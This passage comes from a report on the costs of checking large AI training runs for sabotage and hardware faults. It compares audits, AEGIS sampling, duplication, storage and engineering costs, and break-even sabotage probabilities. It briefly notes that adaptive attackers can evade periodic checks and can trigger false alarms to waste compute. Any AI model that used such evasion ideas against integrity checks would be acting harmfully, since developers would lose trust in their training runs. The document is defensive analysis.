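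Developers might use proofs for a few small calculations where an auditor can't have access to the data. For their own runs, they can give the auditor the data, and recomputation then takes much less compute than a proof. Like an audit, a proof would not detect sabotage if an insider has altered the declared program.

### A bill for 35 million GPU-hours

ByteDance ran AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours across its own training jobs. That is equivalent to running 10,000 GPUs for 146 days, or about 1.7 times the GPU-hours of the Llama 3 run, assuming all 16,000 of its GPUs worked for the full 54 days.

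Rental prices for the H100, a common NVIDIA training GPU, varied widely in 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per GPU-hour for completed rentals on October 16, and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised prices that week. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a similar figure, $2.82, for an index that combines market prices with a survey of contracts. Buyers who commit for longer may pay less. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year contracts cost $2.35 in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. IntuitionLabs lists a much higher price for reserved blocks of H100s from Amazon, $5.97 in October 2026.

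| Option | Extra GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Range from $2.35 to $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training, at most 0.01% | 3,500 | $10,000 | $8,000–$21,000 |
| Periodic tests, 0.7% | 259,000 | $0.71 million | $0.6–1.5 million |
| AEGIS with sampling, 0.86% | 301,000 | $0.82 million | $0.7–1.8 million |
| Random audit, 1% | 350,000 | $0.96 million | $0.8–2.1 million |
| AEGIS with fuller coverage, 2.6% | 910,000 | $2.5 million | $2.1–5.4 million |
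| Full duplication, 100% | 35 million | $96 million | $82–209 million |
| Triplication, 200% | 70 million | $192 million | $165–418 million |

A company that owns its GPUs doesn't pay these prices directly, but it can't use the GPUs for training or rent them out while they run checks.

AEGIS may pay for itself even without sabotage. It found 18 incidents, and each one took about 16,700 GPU-hours, or $46,000, to find. A job with 10,000 GPUs uses that many GPU-hours in an hour and 40 minutes. If finding an incident prevents more than $46,000 of wasted training and debugging, the developer saves money overall and gets any protection against attackers for free.

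Checks find fewer faults per GPU-hour as faulty hardware is removed. Lei and colleagues report that 13 of the incidents came in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs. If AEGIS's compute use was spread evenly, the GPU-hours per incident found rose from about 11,600 to 30,100. A manager considering only accidental faults might then reasonably reduce the sampling, but removing bad hardware does not make deliberate attacks less likely.

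### Costs that the GPU bill leaves out

A 1 percent audit of this run would occupy 100 GPUs for the whole run. One replica of a model the size of Llama 3 needs roughly 128 GPUs, so the smallest practical audit cluster is slightly larger than the sample requires. That cluster can still audit a full step by processing each replica's batch in turn, which takes longer but needs no extra GPUs. The audit GPUs have to be separate from the training cluster, so the developer can't borrow idle machines from it.

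Storing checkpoints can cost as much as the audit. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 4.9 terabytes per checkpoint if each parameter and its two running averages take four bytes each. A run of a million steps that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps would produce 10,000 checkpoints, which would fill 49 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them all would cost almost $1 million a month by the end of the run.

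The developer could instead draw audit samples every day and keep checkpoints for two weeks. That would take about 4.7 petabytes of storage and cost around $450,000 over the run. But if an audit found tampering, the developer could examine only the last two weeks in detail. Keeping one checkpoint from each earlier day would add less than a petabyte and let the developer roll the run back further.

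Engineering is probably the largest cost of the cheap options. Employing ten engineers for a year would cost $5 million, assuming $500,000 each including overheads. That is about six times the computing cost of AEGIS and five times that of a 1 percent audit. The developer can spread this cost over several runs, unlike the cost of duplicated computation. But if auditors used a second training program, it would need updating whenever the first one changed.

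False alarms also take time. If each replay in Gemini 2.5's training took as much computation as an ordinary step, false alarms used about 0.235 percent of the run's computation. On a run of 35 million GPU-hours, that would be about 82,000 GPU-hours, or $225,000. This is a small expense for sensitive alarms, largely because Google automated the response.

Alarms that stop the whole job waste more compute. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter lets training resume within an hour. An hour's pause on 10,000 GPUs wastes 10,000 GPU-hours, or $27,400, not counting the work lost since the last checkpoint. An attacker who could provoke one such alarm every day would waste 1.46 million GPU-hours over the run without needing to corrupt the model. That is about 4 percent of the run's total and almost five times the compute AEGIS uses.

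A developer can limit this damage by capping the time spent on checks during the run, much as AEGIS does, and sending suspicious calculations to machines outside the run. The cap keeps training moving, but if someone triggers more alarms than there is time to check, some suspicious calculations may have to wait or go unchecked.

### The cost of going back

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much compute an accidental fault wastes when engineers look for it by replaying training on parts of the cluster, the method used before SDCHunter. The estimate depends on how often the fault visibly changes the loss. The table applies their percentages to 35 million GPU-hours.

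| How often the fault shows in the loss | Repeating lost training | Finding the GPU | Total at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.011% of the run | 0.029% | $38,000 |
| 1 step in 10 | 0.02% | 0.29% | $300,000 |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.11% | 2.9% | $2.9 million |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 1.51% | 29% | $29 million |

Zheng and colleagues say that retraining actually took much more compute than their figures show. Even so, retraining takes less compute than the search for the fault in every row. For a fault that appears in one step in 100, the search takes 26 times as much compute as the retraining. SDCHunter saves compute mainly by shortening the search, so a developer without such a system would gain much more from better checks than one that already has it.

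Sabotage reverses this balance if the developer can't tell when it began. Suppose engineers find altered software on day 100 and can show only that it was absent on day 70. They have to discard 30 days of work by 10,000 GPUs, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. That is 21 percent of the run and costs about $20 million. If they find the alteration after training has finished and can't date it, they may have to repeat the whole run, which would cost $96 million.

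Frequent audits reduce this loss even when they find nothing, because they give the developer checkpoints that are more likely to be safe. Daily audits with separate software give the developer some basis for choosing where to restart, while watching only the training loss gives almost none.

### When each option pays for itself

Suppose a check costs c, has a chance d of catching sabotage in time, and prevents a loss of V when it does. It pays for itself if the probability of sabotage is greater than

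p = c / (dV).

If c and V are both shares of the run's computing cost, the price of a GPU-hour cancels out. An audit that costs 1 percent of the run and always saves the whole run when there is sabotage breaks even at a 1 percent chance of sabotage, whether GPUs cost $2 an hour or $6.

The next table assumes each check always succeeds. The last column is for a developer who would lose ten times the cost of the computation if a run were ruined, for example because a rival got ahead or customers received a worse product.

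| Option | Prevents the loss of a fifth of the run | Prevents the loss of the whole run | Prevents a loss ten times the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic tests | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| AEGIS with sampling | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Random audit of 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Full duplication | Never | 100% | 10% |
| Triplication | Never | Never | 20% |

Duplicating a training run uses as much compute as the run itself, so saving compute can't justify duplication on its own. Duplication is reasonable only when sabotage would cost far more than the training.

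Real checks sometimes miss an attack, which raises the break-even probability. A 1 percent audit has about a 10 percent chance of catching an attack confined to ten steps out of a million, so each of its break-even figures would be about ten times higher. Periodic tests and AEGIS appear to need slightly less compute than the audit in the table, but an attacker who adapts to them could push d close to zero, so their low break-even figures apply mainly to clumsy attackers and accidental faults.

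Adding $5 million for engineering and $450,000 for storage brings the cost of the 1 percent audit to $6.4 million. If the audit saves the whole run, its break-even probability is 6.7 percent. If five runs share the software, the cost per run falls to $2.4 million and the break-even probability to 2.5 percent. For a developer who would lose ten times the cost of the run, the probability falls further, to 0.25 percent.

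A larger audit is usually better value than duplicating the whole run. Auditing 26 percent of the run gives a 95 percent chance of detecting an attack on ten steps and costs about $25 million in computation. Full duplication costs another $71 million and adds only five percentage points. Even if sabotage were certain and would cost ten times as much as the run, the extra $71 million would exceed the expected savings. Full duplication would catch an error before the next update, but a developer could get much of that benefit by auditing soon after each step.

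There is no reliable estimate of the probability of sabotage to compare with these thresholds. A developer can still consider whether its own risk seems lower than 1 in 400, the break-even figure for the shared audit software in the costliest case above. A small research team might reasonably conclude that it is, but a company that expects interest from foreign intelligence services would find that conclusion harder to justify.

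The calculation also depends on the kind of attacker. If an attacker alters shared software, d is zero for a duplicate that runs it, so no probability of sabotage would justify spending the $96 million. An audit that uses the same software would also fail, but it would cost only 1 percent as much. Spending $5 million to build and maintain an independent version for the auditors would do more against this attacker than any number of duplicates that run the altered software.
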